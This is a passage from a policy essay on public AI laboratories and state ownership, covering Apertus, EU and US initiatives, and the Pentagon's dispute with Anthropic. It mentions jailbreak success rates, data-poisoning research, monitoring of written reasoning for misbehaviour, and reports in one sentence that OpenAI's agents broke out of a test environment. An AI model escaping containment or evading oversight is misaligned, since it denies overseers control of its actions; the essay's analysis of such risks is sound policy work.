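The public genome project had been running for eight years when Celera arrived, and already had maps, trained staff and a network of laboratories. A new public AI laboratory would, like Celera, enter a field in which its competitors had more experience. Celera's entry made the public project speed up, and there is no reason to assume that private AI developers would slow down in response to a public entrant.

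The race also had a fixed goal. Both sides were sequencing essentially the same human genome, so the public project could make Celera's data less valuable by catching up once. A gene sequence remains useful for decades, but an AI model may fall behind within months, so a public laboratory would have to keep pace with its private rivals for as long as it wanted customers to see its models as an alternative.

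Scientists could also check the quality of a sequence by repeating the work. The public laboratories exchanged samples of their data to look for errors. Outsiders can test an AI model too, but they cannot be sure that it will behave as safely in a new situation as it did in the test.

Finishing the genome early endangered few people. A mistake in the draft could mislead a researcher, but the laboratories could correct it in the next version. Faster AI development may leave less time to find dangerous behaviour before a model can do serious harm.

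The more immediate danger from genome research was that employers or insurers might discriminate against people because of their genes. The public project spent 3 to 5 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, which Collins and colleagues describe as a first for a large scientific project. They report that more than 40 American states passed laws against genetic discrimination, many of which used model wording from this research. The research therefore influenced private companies by helping legislators write rules those companies had to follow. Collins and colleagues do not claim that the programme led Celera to adopt similar practices voluntarily.

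## Public AI models so far, from Apertus to Europe's joint laboratory

Apertus, Europe's best-known public AI model, started well behind its private rivals, unlike the Human Genome Project. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025.

Apertus is closer to a public research laboratory than to a public option, because its developers publish a model for others to adapt rather than sell a finished chatbot. When version 1.5 came out in July 2026, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's three leaders, said it was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026).

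### What the Swiss team published

Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) trained both on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was not in English. The team used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 graphics processors in Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano.

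The team released the finished model, many intermediate versions, the training code, the scripts that rebuild the training data and its tests, all under licences that allow commercial use. It also planted passages in the training data so that researchers could study memorisation and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model through the text it learns from. Outsiders cannot do this kind of research on GPT or Claude because their developers do not publish the training data.

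The team used only openly available text and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of crawling by AI companies. If a site had opted out as of January 2025, the team excluded older copies of it too. It also filtered out personal information and toxic material.

The Apertus team used a method called the Goldfish objective to stop the model from reproducing its training text word for word. A language model normally learns to predict every token in a passage, but this method skips some tokens, so the model never learns the passage as an unbroken sequence. In tests, Apertus did not reproduce books even after training on them 128 times. The exceptions were mostly famous texts such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which appear online in many slightly different layouts, so the model could learn from one copy a token it had skipped in another.

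Supporters of yardstick competition hope for this kind of demonstration. Private developers can no longer claim that it is impossible to train a large model while respecting website owners' wishes, though they can still argue that the result is not good enough to sell.

### Why Apertus is behind

In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus extensively, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. That is one user's judgement, but the Apertus team's own tests also show a large gap, even with older open-weight models of the same size.

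| Test (higher is better) | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge in many languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Following instructions | 75.2 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.3 |
| Coding and mathematics (average) | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.3 | 74.6 |

Llama comes from Meta, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba and OLMo from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

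A shortage of computing power explains much of the gap between Apertus and the frontier, since the leading companies train larger models and can run many more experiments. But it does not explain the gap with Llama. Meta's 70-billion-parameter models were also trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the final training run took a similar amount of computation. Before either model was trained to follow instructions, Apertus matched Llama 3.1 70B on general language tests, averaging 67.5 against 67.3, but was already behind on factual knowledge, at 58.9 against 66.7.

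The data rules probably account for part of that difference. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a government-backed programme that has adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages, told Swissinfo that truly open developers have to do without some data and that this affects performance. Private developers can use licensed or undisclosed text.

Openness cannot fully explain why Apertus lags, because OLMo is also fully open, has fewer than half as many parameters, and still does better on most of these tests. The Allen Institute concentrated on English, while the Swiss team spread its training across many languages, which helps explain why Apertus is slightly ahead on the multilingual test. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most of the other models had additional reinforcement learning, which improves mathematics and coding, while Apertus had not yet had any. The lag therefore reflects money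 as well as choices about languages and training.

Version 1.5 understands images and audio, and is better at reasoning and using software tools. Artificialy and Liip, a Zurich digital agency, both found it an improvement, though Artificialy still rates it below other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. The team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027, and Magnolfi considers two years an enormous gap in a field that advances every three months.

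### The first year of use

Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, fewer than Meta's small Llama 3.1 model had received in a single month. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, told Swissinfo he knew of at least 70 organisations or projects using Apertus and more than 100 versions derived from it.

The canton of Ticino has chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles sensitive documents in several languages and does not want to send them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model on its own equipment to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Liip had not used Apertus for any client by late 2026, because the model's answers strayed too often from the sources it was given.

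These users chose Apertus for the languages it supports, its openness and the control it gives them over their data. They might otherwise have been a private company's customers, so the exit mechanism works on a small scale. But none is reported to have left a private developer because its models were dangerous, and a few dozen deployments are too few for OpenAI or Anthropic to notice.

### Safety tests

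Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus for social bias, toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. The last test, HarmBench, includes requests about biological and chemical weapons, cybercrime and harassment. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, so lower is better. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.

| Model | Developer | Direct requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
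|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B | Consortium with EU funding | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Salamandra 7B | Spanish public supercomputing centre | 10.3 | 15.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | American non-profit | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 24.7 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 29.1 | 53.5 |

The three models with public backing refused direct harmful requests more often than Meta's and Google's. This is modest evidence that public developers of open models can be at least as careful as private ones. But the public models vary widely in their resistance to jailbreaks, and Apertus does only slightly better than Llama. Apertus's Swiss developers chose not to work on jailbreak resistance because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safety training. They left that protection to whoever deploys the model.

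Another test covered harmful requests in 12 languages. On requests about crime, where lower scores are better, the larger Apertus model scored 39 in English, 38 in Vietnamese and 44 in Korean, so switching languages was not an easy way around its refusals. But the team had trained the model to converse in 149 languages and could not test most of them.

Team members also checked by hand whether the model would help with weapons, medical disinformation or propaganda in less common languages. They found room for improvement but nothing they thought justified delaying the release. They set up a public system for reporting dangerous answers.

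Private developers of frontier models publish safety documents called system cards, which now cover different dangers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares what they disclose about a model's written reasoning, which overseers can read to catch misbehaviour. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI measured how much this reading helps, which no developer had done before in a standard release. It later disclosed that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was notably harder to monitor. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also publish such results but define their measures differently.

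The Apertus technical report includes tests for harmful answers but none for deception, sabotage or hidden reasoning, partly because version 1.0 was too weak to pose much danger by acting on its own. The missing tests will become more relevant with version 1.5, which has better reasoning and tool use.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test for serious dangers and report incidents. Apertus is below this threshold. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens).

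So the public model's developers have been far more open about how they made it, while the private companies have published more about the dangers of advanced models. The Swiss tests do have the advantage that anyone can repeat them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that private developers often give too little detail for others to repeat theirs.

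### Whether private developers became more open

*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for models in government use, rated 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. Apertus 70B came first with 38 points out of 42. The best models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 31, and the average was 26.9. The smaller Apertus model scored 32 even though the same technical report covers both Apertus models, so the scoring may be somewhat noisy.

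The best record of whether private developers followed is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether they disclose their data sources or their tests for risk. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the index, whose third edition appeared in December 2025. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which studied disclosure in October 2026, still used that edition's indicators.

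| Edition | Developers | Average score | Highest score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers collected information that was already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same indicators, but companies submitted reports and could disclose new information |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | New indicators; researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies |

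Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. Companies that submitted reports disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index helped cause the improvement, along with other pressures. If so, a questionnaire and a ranking run by academics had the effect that supporters of public AI expect from a public competitor.

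The improvement did not last. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral, a French company known for its open-weight models, lost 37 points, Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Google, Anthropic and Amazon each lost between two and six. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing certain information. But the indicators had changed, and Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, which could explain part of its fall. The 2025 edition also included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI's score of 14 lowered the average.

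Apertus came out three months before the index's 2025 edition, so it had little time to influence the scores. But publicly supported open models predate the index. In 2022, an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, a fully open model, on a French public supercomputer. Since the index began, average scores have risen and then fallen, while more fully open models have appeared.

This pattern cannot show that public models made companies more secretive, or that they had no effect, because companies might have disclosed even less without them. Copyright lawsuits gave developers a new reason to hide their data during these years, and Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A company that published its training data, as Apertus's developers did, might give evidence to the people suing it. New laws in the EU and California, however, required more openness. A convincing test would compare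 companies that faced a public competitor with similar ones that did not, but every frontier developer sells in much the same world market.

More recent evidence also counts against the idea that companies copied Apertus. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026, almost a year after Apertus came out, and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

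Wan and colleagues think the large American developers want to avoid a very low score but have no strong reason to earn a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs finished at the top. They sell mainly to businesses, which may be more willing than consumers to demand documentation. A public model might therefore have more influence if buyers could use it as a benchmark in contracts.

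### Competition that already exists

Private developers already face cheap open-weight competitors, most of them Chinese. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model on 1 September 2026 was only three points behind the best closed one on a widely used capability index, at 60 per cent of the price. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by a little over four months on average.

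The lag can be much longer on difficult work. In October, First Proof (2026) gave AI systems ten research problems in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, while a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none. Reviewers generally considered the Kimi-based system weaker than the leading model of December 2025, which would put it at least ten months behind.

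Open-weight rivals have probably changed what some American companies release. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong reasoning model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. That August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models in more than five years. So open competitors can influence a leading developer if their models are good enough. But OpenAI did not publish the training data, and the change concerned access rather than safety.

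A public model two years behind adds very little to this pressure on price. But it serves people who want neither an American nor a Chinese supplier, and it gives scientists training data that Moonshot and Alibaba do not provide. A public model good enough to take many more customers could reduce the revenue that makes safety worth paying for.

Apertus has so far shown no sign of crowding out private open developers. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in the month Apertus was released, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. People complain instead about displacement within public research, because Apertus takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing power. Lavrovsky acknowledges a debate about whether it should.

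The European Union's newer projects could have a larger effect on companies like Mistral, because they give selected developers public computing power and compete with those companies for researchers and investors.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the European Commission and EuroHPC, the body that manages Europe's shared supercomputers, invited European developers to propose a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. According to EuroHPC JU (2026), they aimed to close Europe's gap in the most advanced AI.

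A consortium called EUROPA won the prize in June. Domyn, a private company in Milan, leads the consortium, which will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. Domyn (2026) says the prize includes access to up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing capacity. Unless the Commission also gains control over the model, EUROPA is a publicly subsidised private project rather than a publicly owned one. A company that has to earn money after the prize runs out will have much the same incentives as its rivals.

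In *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the European Commission promises a model at the forefront of global capabilities and emphasises openness and strategic autonomy, but does not mention safety testing. The AI Act's stricter rules may fill this gap, depending on the model's design. If all 400 billion parameters were used for each of 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold for those rules. The competition encouraged a more efficient design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. With 40 billion active, training would take only 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold, although the Commission can also apply the stricter rules to smaller models it considers risky.

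### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint laboratory with the European Commission. It combines public computing capacity with private investment, according to the French president's official announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be a non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

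The public contribution is mostly computing time. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of French press coverage, reports 100 million processor hours a year. That would keep about 11,400 processors running continuously, slightly more than Switzerland's whole Alps system has. It would be a great deal for academic research, but Elon Musk's company xAI already had about 200,000 processors at one site in 2025.

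The funding gap is even larger. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. That is roughly 70 times the European laboratory's initial funding, which has to last several years. The laboratory therefore cannot win by training larger models of the same kind. It plans to study new designs, such as models that learn how the physical world behaves. If one of them works, it might make better use of a small budget.

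Private funding makes it more important who controls the laboratory. If companies supply most of the money, they may want research that helps their products, a form of industry capture. An independent board could resist this, but a non-profit structure alone does not guarantee one, since OpenAI also began as a non-profit. The laboratory's influence on safety will depend on who appoints its managers and whether anyone outside it can delay a release.

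The project's political purpose is clearer. Telecompaper describes it as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. At the same Paris meeting, eight large European companies also promised to work together on AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that President Emmanuel Macron said at the end of the meeting that Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race". His remarks suggest that slowing rival developers down is not his government's aim for the project.

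In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a competitor as far behind as Apertus has no effect on the leaders, but one that came close while trying to win would push them to take fewer precautions. The European laboratory is unlikely to get that close on its present budget.

### Releasing a model that nobody can recall

The Apertus team cannot withdraw a version that people have downloaded, whereas OpenAI can withdraw a model by switching off access to it. If somebody found that a downloaded version of Apertus helped with a dangerous task, the team could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it.

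Developers of an open model also can't rely on training it to refuse harmful requests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that users can undo this with further training, which is why they say they filtered the training data. But their filters mainly removed personal and toxic material. Removing everything that might help someone make a weapon would be harder, because much of it is ordinary chemistry and biology, and a model trained without it would be less useful to scientists.

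For now, the danger is small because Apertus is weak. Someone who wanted help with a cyberattack could download a more capable Chinese model, so taking Apertus offline would protect hardly anyone. Its openness also has some safety benefits, since researchers can study how its training data led to a particular fault.

A public model that lags the frontier by two years is fairly safe to release openly but has little influence. A model closer to the frontier would have more influence, but publishing it could give everyone a dangerous ability that only a few companies had controlled.

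EUROPA has promised an open model at the forefront of global capabilities before anyone knows what it will be able to do. If tests uncover a serious danger, the consortium will have to break its promise or publish the model anyway, while politicians and funders expect the release they paid for. The Commission could avoid this by making publication conditional on passing safety tests judged by an outside body. Until the model passed, the developers would also have to withhold the complete data and training code, because a well-funded group could use them to rebuild it.

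## The US government as partner, customer and would-be owner

The US government owns no frontier model, but it works with and buys from the companies that build them. In 2026, politicians began to discuss taking shares in those companies or taking them over. The government's behaviour as a partner and customer is the best available evidence of how it would behave as an owner. That evidence includes a dispute in which a private developer wanted to keep limits on dangerous uses of its model and the government wanted to remove them.

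### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs it and hopes to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The mission connects the department's 17 national laboratories, including the three that design nuclear weapons. Its director, Darío Gil, used to run research at IBM.

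In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed memorandums of understanding, which usually create no binding duties, with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (Department of Energy, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, IBM and the chip designer Nvidia among them. By July 2026 the Genesis Mission's partners had promised more than $800 million in computing power, access to models, expertise and money, according to the Department of Energy (2026). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. Some researchers suspect that their own budgets are paying for the mission. Gil, the mission's chief, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One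 Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

The laboratories rely on private companies for general-purpose models. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reports that Reflection AI, an American start-up, will supply them with open-weight models in exchange for use of the department's computers. Reflection had not yet released a frontier open-weight model when it announced the partnership in May 2026. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, compared research on a closed model to rocket science without being allowed to take the rocket apart. Laskin has a commercial interest in open models, but his point supports the argument that officials learn about AI by building it.

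In August 2026 the Department of Energy announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific research. It will develop the model with Arcee, an American company whose largest existing model has 400 billion parameters. The department describes Genesis-Science-1 as a shared public asset (Department of Energy, 2026). The model would count as publicly owned only if the department, not Arcee, decided when to release it, change it or stop work on it.

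Universities, companies and laboratories can offer data and tests for the model. The Department of Energy (2026) lists five stages of review: scientific fit, rights and handling, the readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. None explicitly checks for dangerous knowledge, although "rights and handling" might cover it. Such a check matters for an open-weight model meant to help with biology. The schedule was also tight, with applications to supply the first batch of training data closing on 14 August and data from successful applicants due by 28 August.

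A specialised tool for scientists will take few customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Genesis can hardly influence them through competition. It could still influence them by giving the government technical knowledge and offering researchers another employer.

### Whether a dependent partner can discipline its suppliers

Sitaraman and Pascal complained in 2024 that public computing programmes relied on the dominant AI firms, and Genesis relies on them too. If one of its laboratories found a serious fault in a partner's model and published the result, the mission might lose that partner's support. The promised $800 million averages about $20 million for each of the consortium's 41 companies, non-profits and foundations. Anthropic's revenue was running at almost $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company of that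 size would lose little by leaving the consortium, while the department would have to replace what the company had supplied. This imbalance could lead to industry capture even if nobody acted improperly.

But the Department of Energy does not regulate AI companies, so they have less to gain from capturing it than a power company has from capturing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The department has several competing suppliers of models, and no company can withdraw an open-weight model that the department's laboratories have already downloaded. The laboratories also have knowledge that the companies need. For example, only people with access to classified information can properly judge whether a model reveals dangerous nuclear information, and Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, to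 test Claude for this.

Events in early 2026 support part of this reply. In March the National Nuclear Security Administration ordered Anthropic to stop work and told its own teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's models, less than three months after the department had announced the company as a partner. An agency that Anthropic had captured would not have done that. But the agency was following a presidential order unrelated to any fault its scientists had found, so political capture looks like a more immediate danger for Genesis than industry capture.

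### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The president's order arose from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side contested.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do or switch off a model it had delivered.

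In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI had made possible. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

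On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

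Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the official who had written its justification, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

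### Two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

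She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law.

That law, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. In the majority's view, this does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Anthropic could not alter a model it had already delivered, but the Pentagon would need newer versions, and Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deliberate deception, and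 Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. The government has nevertheless kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model especially good at finding security flaws. According to news reports in the spring, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

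### Whether governments want stricter limits

In this dispute the company wanted stricter limits than the government did, although supporters of public AI often assume that a government in control of a model would be more cautious than a company. The company's objection to autonomous weapons was also an ordinary safety argument about how often the model would make mistakes.

The Pentagon had a serious case too. Voters elect the president and Congress, not Amodei, to decide how the country fights. The appeals court worried that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, endangering soldiers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses. His employer, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank close to Trump.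 The Pentagon also adopted a directive in 2012 that required appropriate human judgement over the use of force, though it can rewrite its directives.

The same administration has asked for more caution elsewhere. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day government review before release. Lichtenberg notes that Trump had backed out of signing a reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier. So the government seems to want to know what a new model can do, but does not want a supplier to limit how it uses that model. Those preferences are consistent, and a government that owned a model would probably have both.

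If the Pentagon had owned Claude, there would probably have been no public dispute. Because Anthropic was independent, it could refuse, publish its reasons and sue. The head of a government laboratory who objected to an order from the defence secretary could resign or be fired, and the laboratory could not claim that its owner had violated its freedom of speech. Outsiders might never have learned of the objection. The public often learned of internal warnings at TVA and the weapons laboratories only years later.

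Private ownership did not preserve the limits either, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that no other supplier had raised the same concerns. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Under the appeals court's reading, training a model to refuse a military task can count as manipulation, so a developer that wants government contracts now has a financial reason not to train its models to refuse. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Some employees at OpenAI and Google resisted this pressure and filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

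This is one dispute under one administration, and another government might have asked for tighter limits than Anthropic did. But elections can change who controls a publicly owned model, and a new administration could change the limits on its use.

### Political conditions on purchases

Governments can also use purchasing to influence a model's output. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it excludes. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks these rules, the developer may have to pay to remove the model.

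It is reasonable to want a model that civil servants use to be neutral, but the officials who judge its neutrality answer to a president with strong views about which ideas are dogma. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in his February order against it. A developer with other customers can refuse to adapt its main model, or it can make a separate version for the government. A public developer funded only by the government could do neither, which is the same weakness that Hungary's public broadcasters had.

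The order usefully lets developers show that they comply by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. An agency could likewise require companies that want a contract to disclose the results of tests for deception or sabotage. The government would not need to own a model to do this. The order did not ask for such tests, which suggests that a government's power as a customer helps safety only when the government makes safety a priority in what it buys.

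### Three plans for public ownership

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the largest American AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on their stock, payable in shares. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote these shares to block decisions that hurt the American people. The president would nominate its members from a list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund would also have seats on company boards. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate out their AI business.

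The other ownership ideas of 2026 are less detailed or apply only in certain circumstances. Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI companies, which he called a "partnership" with the American public. OpenAI's Sam Altman had privately suggested a government stake to officials before Senator Sanders announced his plan. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman told the senator he wanted the public to have equity but could not support 50 per cent.

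Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed a public option in 2024 and went further in August 2026 with *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the two companies may never earn enough to satisfy investors, because new models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. They say the government should turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their data centres like public utilities if the companies fail.

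| Plan | What the public would own | Who would decide on safety | What the state would gain from faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Sanders | Half of the largest AI companies | Managers and boards, with a public commission voting half the shares | A larger fund and larger payments to every American |
| Trump and Altman | A smaller stake, not yet specified | Probably the companies' managers | More valuable shares, and perhaps dividends |
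| Schneier and Nathan Sanders | All of OpenAI and Anthropic, if investors abandon them | Public managers, overseen by Congress | No dividends, but political credit for new capabilities |

Senator Sanders's plan would give the public the most power over companies that are still succeeding, but less than 50 per cent suggests. With half of the votes, the public could block a shareholder resolution but would need help from private investors to pass one. Shareholders also rarely vote on how long to test a model. Managers decide that, and the board can replace managers, so the board seats might matter more than the votes. The president could also weaken the commission by leaving its seats empty, as has happened at the board that oversees safety at the weapons laboratories.

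A smaller stake might give the state an interest in the companies' profits without much influence over them. The government already owns about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel, but it has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that the stake is now worth five times what the government paid. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the Treasury a reason to welcome rapid growth but no power to order another month of tests. Senator Sanders's staff said he wanted 50 per cent so that the public would have decision-making power.

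Schneier and Nathan Sanders would remove the profit motive entirely and end the duplicate training runs of two competing companies. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, merging the two leading projects increased their lead and let them take more precautions. But Schneier and Sanders want to cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let anyone who objects leave. Many would presumably go to Google, Meta or xAI, which would reduce the lead again. They also dismiss artificial general intelligence as a "fanciful" goal and offer no plan for containing a model that breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents had done the month before. In any case, investors have not abandoned both companies, as Anthropic's share sale in November showed.

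### The state as shareholder

A state that owns shares gains when the companies grow and sell more. The senator's office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 per cent a year. That is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. If a long pause in development lowered the companies' value by 10 per cent, everyone's payment would fall by about $100 a year. A politician who supported the pause would have to defend that loss, while voters would not see the accident it had prevented. The senator's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but people who had come to rely on the payments would still notice the fall.

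How much this matters for safety depends on whether the commission considers only the fund's value or also harm to the public. The $10 million test in the earlier example would leave a company $5 million worse off, so a fund with half the shares would lose $2.5 million. A commission that looked only at the fund's value would vote against the test, while one that represented the public would accept the loss because the test would prevent $45 million in harm to other people. The bill's supporters have in mind a commission that represents the public, but the annual payments would create pressure to consider only the fund's value.

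A public fund that owned half of every leading developer would gain little when one of them took customers from another. It would therefore have less reason than ordinary investors to want any of them to hurry, and it could press all the boards to accept the same pause. Supporters of public share ownership barely mention this safety advantage. The companies find a shared pause hard to arrange themselves. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic did not. Coordination through a common owner might break competition law unless Congress allowed it, and it would not restrain foreign developers.

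Senator Sanders's office cites the funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents. Both get their money from oil, an industry in which governments have faced this conflict of interest before. In the United States, the Minerals Management Service used to both collect the government's income from offshore drilling and regulate its safety. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 and killed eleven workers, a national commission concluded that the pursuit of revenue had weakened the agency's safety oversight. The government then split the agency to separate the two jobs. Norway had moved offshore safety to a separate regulator in 2004, although the state still owned most of the country's largest oil company.

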